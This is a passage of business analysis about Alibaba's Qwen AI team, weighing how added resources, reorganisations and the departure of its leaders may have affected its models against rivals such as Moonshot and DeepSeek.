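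Over the same period, Alibaba also promised the team more resources and reorganised its AI businesses three times. Its cloud unit's AI revenue reached 8.97 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) in the first quarter, after 11 quarters of growth above 100 percent, according to the June TMTPost commentary. That gave Alibaba more money to spend on models, but it also meant more paying customers competing for the same chips. Extra resources could have made up for the loss of experienced people, but Alibaba hasn't published enough about either to separate their effects.

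There is no second Qwen team with the same resources and its original leaders to compare against. Moonshot and DeepSeek are poor substitutes because their staff, budgets and methods differ from Alibaba's and also changed during the year. If Lin, Yu and Hui had stayed, Qwen might have matched Kimi K3.1 Pro by November, or it might have done worse under the same chip shortage. The investor's longer estimate, a year, also doesn't end until March 2027, and Alibaba should have released the smaller Qwen4 models by then.
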